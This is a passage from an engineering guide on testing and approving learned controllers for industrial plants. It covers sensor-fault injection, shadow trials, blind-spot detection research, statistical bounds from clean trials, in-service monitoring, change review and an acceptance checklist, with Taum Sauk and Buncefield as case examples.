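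| Freezing | Repeat the last value with fresh timestamps while the plant changes | No alarm by the last safe moment | A sensor that sticks and frees itself |
| Swapped channels | Exchange two units' readings while one unit is failing | The controller acts on the healthy unit | Crossed command wires |
| Lost data | Remove single readings, long stretches and several sensors at once | The controller treats the gap as a normal value | Wrong values that arrive on time |

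A test for swapped channels needs to check the controller's action as well as the alarm. When channels are swapped, an alarm on the hottest branch still works, but the controller may cut the wrong branch's load.

The size and direction of a fault matter as much as its name. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which tests forecasting programs rather than controllers, cites aerospace literature with constant errors of 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value. Its own "drift" test adds a constant positive offset, whereas Saad Saoud's drift is a random walk with an average of zero. A certificate that says "passed drift test" could mean either, so the approver should ask for the formula. A test with only positive offsets would have missed the danger at Taum Sauk, where the sensors read low.

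Engineers can judge the results by comparing the controller with an identical one that receives the true values. In Saad Saoud's simulated building, eight times the normal drift made the fixed rule choose differently in 7.00% of decisions. It ventilated needlessly in 4.07% and failed to ventilate in 2.94%, yet air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed. Saad Saoud set limits for unacceptable divergence in advance, and none of 48 combinations of controller, drift and missing data crossed them. Setting limits in advance is worth copying, but each plant needs its own. Where a missed intervention is 100 times worse than a needless one, the approver needs to see the rate of each, because a single mismatch rate combines them.

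A test can also introduce a fault. Buncefield's high-level switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering and didn't fit it, so after routine tests the lever could stay in, or fall into, the position that disabled the switch. Testers should therefore prove that the device works again after every injected fault.

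### Run beside the existing controller

Next, the new controller receives live readings and logs the commands it would give, while the existing controller runs the plant. Whenever the two controllers' commands differ, engineers check the readings against an independent measurement. This exposes late readings, mismatched units and operating conditions that the simulator lacked.

It also gives a false-alarm rate, which CISA recommends comparing with the rate of real events. A controller that decides every five minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of decisions will produce nearly three false alarms a day and more than 1,000 a year. If a real emergency comes once a year, staff will soon stop responding to the alarms.

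The new controller fails the trial if it proposes an unacceptable command, if its inputs regularly exceed their age limits, or if staff can't handle its alarms. Passing still leaves a serious gap. The old controller determines which states the plant enters, so the new one may not be tested on the states its own commands would cause. In Darmstadt, for example, the learned policy constantly switched the heat storage, and a trial that left the fixed rules in charge would not have produced the readings that result from that switching.

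The first period of real control should therefore be short and easy to reverse, like the alternating days in Luo and colleagues' cooling trials. A fair comparison takes planning. In Darmstadt, the researchers gave both controllers the same operating mode and heat demand but couldn't give them the same starting temperatures, so they compared normalised figures such as cost per kilowatt-hour. Published results can rarely replace such a trial. Ullah and colleagues cite a review of reinforcement learning for building climate control in which fewer than a quarter of the studies were tried in a real building.

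### Search for blind spots

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies how an expert's feedback could reveal confusions that the designers missed. Its example is a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On the road, the car can't tell an ambulance from other traffic, so it drives on when it should pull over.

Let A(x, a) be 0 if action a is acceptable in state x, and 1 if it isn't. In the notation used earlier, with h for the observation function and π for the policy, an observation y is a blind spot if

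there is a real state x with h(x) = y and A(x, π(y)) = 1

One unacceptable action proves a blind spot, because the definition requires only one such state. Seeing only acceptable actions doesn't rule one out, because a state where the same observation leads to an unacceptable action may not have come up yet. In the earlier pump example, 0.5% of the identical readings came from a failing pump. If an engineer inspects the pump at 300 of those readings, chosen at random, the chance of finding it healthy every time is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%.

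The researchers compared five kinds of feedback. Some showed only that the expert would have acted differently, which is ambiguous because both actions may be acceptable. A program estimated how reliable the labels were, combined them, and trained a classifier to predict blind spots in observations the expert hadn't labelled. Because blind spots were rare, the program repeated those examples in training, then adjusted the classifier's threshold to correct for the repetition.

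They tested the method on two simple games. In Catcher, the agent learned to move a paddle under falling fruit. In the changed version, some fruit on the right of the screen was bad and carried a penalty of 100, but the agent couldn't observe the fruit's type. In FlappyBird, the agent learned to fly a bird high between pipes. The changed version penalised flying high near copper pipes, which the agent couldn't tell from steel ones. A second program, trained with the missing information, acted as the expert. A strict expert accepted only the best action, while a lenient one objected only to serious mistakes.

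The table gives Catcher's results on observations without labels. The F1 score combines the share of real blind spots it found with the share of its warnings that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Feedback | Strict expert | Lenient expert |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's action in random states | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Shows its own action in random states | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Plays the game while the agent compares actions | 0.477 | 0.274 |
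| Plays, then judges the actions that differed | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Watches the agent and corrects it | 0.461 | 0.520 |

Random states worked best, but a person can't easily give feedback on them. Demonstrations did badly with the lenient expert because a good player stays away from bad fruit, so the agent never received labels for the dangerous positions its own policy would reach.

The researchers then let the agent ask for help wherever the classifier predicted a blind spot. In FlappyBird with the lenient expert, an agent that never asked scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. With a classifier trained on corrections, the agent scored −125 and asked in 14% of steps. With one trained on demonstrations with later judgement, it scored −373, worse than never asking, because the training data included the early stages of the dangerous flight labelled as safe.

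This result matters for the trial that runs the new controller beside an existing one, because that trial resembles a demonstration. The log contains only the states that the old controller visits, and a disagreement between the two controllers doesn't show which one is wrong. Experts therefore also need to review what the new controller does when it is in control, using a simulator if testing on the plant is too dangerous.

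The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. In Catcher, bad fruit fell only on the right, so position was a clue. Without such a clue, the classifier can't extend a warning from one observation to others.

Later work addressed some of the weaknesses. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (2019), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues used demonstrations to identify features that the human relies on and the agent lacks, then transferred control between the two. They also note that humans have blind spots too, so an expert's approval isn't proof of safety. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues acknowledge that the original method worked poorly in some settings. They added a few corrections to the demonstrations and extended each correction to the states likely to follow. They also stopped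 assuming a perfect expert and a perfectly trained agent, and performance was as good or occasionally better. The experiments again used two games, so they are better evidence for the reasoning than for how the method would perform in a plant.

### What clean trials prove

If a controller fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

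(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, which is an expected loss of $20,000 per occasion if a failure costs $2 million. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials. The exact formula is better for small n. By that formula, a language-model agent that replays an incident ten times without failing could still have a failure rate as high as 26%.

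One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. If engineers then repair the controller, they have to start counting again, because the other 299 trials tested a different controller. Trials must also be independent, so 300 readings from one simulated blockage count as one trial.

Above all, the trials have to include the critical state. Suppose a controller passes 10,000 trials drawn from ordinary operation, which puts the upper bound on its overall failure rate at 0.03%. If the critical state arises once in 5,000 trials, only about two of them tested it, and two clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78% in that state. If no trial entered it, the controller could fail there every time and still have passed. The overall bound would still apply in service if critical states stayed equally rare, but a new controller may change how often they occur. Engineers should force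 the simulator into each critical state and report the number of trials for each.

### Watch the readings in service

Sensors that passed every test can fail later, so the plant needs continuous checks that related readings agree. Tank level should match accumulated inflow and outflow, heat removed should match flow and temperature change, and a machine's response should match its last command. An alarm for steady values should depend on whether the quantity ought to be changing. A level reading that stays the same for ten minutes is normal in an idle tank, but it suggests a fault if the tank is receiving 550 cubic metres an hour.

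Each alarm needs someone responsible for it and a required response. The gauge at Buncefield had stuck intermittently since it was serviced in August 2005, and *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) counts 14 faults in three months. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, neither the managers nor the maintenance contractors responded effectively. A written rule could have forbidden automatic filling that relied on the gauge once it had stuck a second time without explanation, until someone found the cause.

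CISA also recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps and setting thresholds for returning to conventional control. It urges particular caution when AI acts directly on a plant, because problems can escalate before operators notice. The log should include both the raw readings and the observations computed from them, so that investigators can tell whether an error came from the sensor or the calculation.

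### Review every change

A new sensor, offset, unit, software version or summary formula changes the observation function h, so earlier test results may no longer apply. At Taum Sauk, staff added an offset to the display, and somebody moved the backup probes without recording it. At Buncefield, a design change made the padlock essential to the replacement switch, but the manufacturer didn't tell the installer or the site.

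Small changes can disable a limit. Suppose a controller stops a machine when water exceeds 45 °F, and a technician fits a sensor that reports in Celsius. Water at 68 °F (20 °C) now registers as 20, which is below the limit, so the controller doesn't stop the machine.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or relocated sensor | Comparison with an independent measurement, then the injected faults |
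| New offset or unit | Every limit, formula and model input that uses the reading |
| New software or model version | All incident replays and critical pairs |
| New summary formula | All critical pairs, the reward and the scores |

### Score the controller with a separate signal

A controller's success measure can miss a misreading if the measure is calculated from the same faulty signal. Suppose a cooling controller aims for 22 °C, but the room thermometer reads 3 °C low. The controller will hold the reading at 22 °C and the room at 25 °C. The comfort score, calculated from that reading, will be perfect, and the energy bill will fall because the room gets less cooling, so the sensor fault will look like an improvement in the controller.

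At Taum Sauk, the log for the night of the breach would likewise have shown a successful stop just below the automatic limit. The score should come from a sensor that the controller doesn't use, from regular manual measurements, or from consequences such as complaints and equipment damage. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that when a learned model evaluates another controller, its results count as evidence only if the model is sufficiently independent of the system under test and its simulations cover the conditions in which that system will work.

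### Acceptance checklist

The approver should refuse or restrict release if any of this evidence is missing.

| Item | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Critical states | A signed table of critical pairs, with the right action and the time available for each |
| Observations | The source, unit, range, age limit and formula for every input |
| Past incidents | Replay results, including at least one incident that the designers didn't use |
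| Simulated pairs | Commands in both states of every pair, and a check of the simulator against plant data |
| Sensor faults | The size, direction and duration of each injected fault, and the point at which the controller first acted wrongly |
| Restoration | Proof that every sensor and interlock worked again after testing |
| Trial beside the existing controller | Every disagreement with an independent verdict, and the false-alarm rate |
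| Blind spots | Expert review of the controller's own actions, including states that the old controller avoids |
| Number of trials | Independent trials and failures for each critical state, with the 95% upper bound |
| Fallback | A test of each fallback in every state that could still be plausible when it starts |
| Monitoring | Limits for disagreement and steady values, a named owner, and the action that follows an alarm |
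| Success measure | At least one measurement that the controller doesn't use |
| Changes | A version record for sensors, offsets, units, software and formulas, with the tests that each change triggers |
| Authority | The name of the person on each shift who can switch the controller off, and the date of the last drill |
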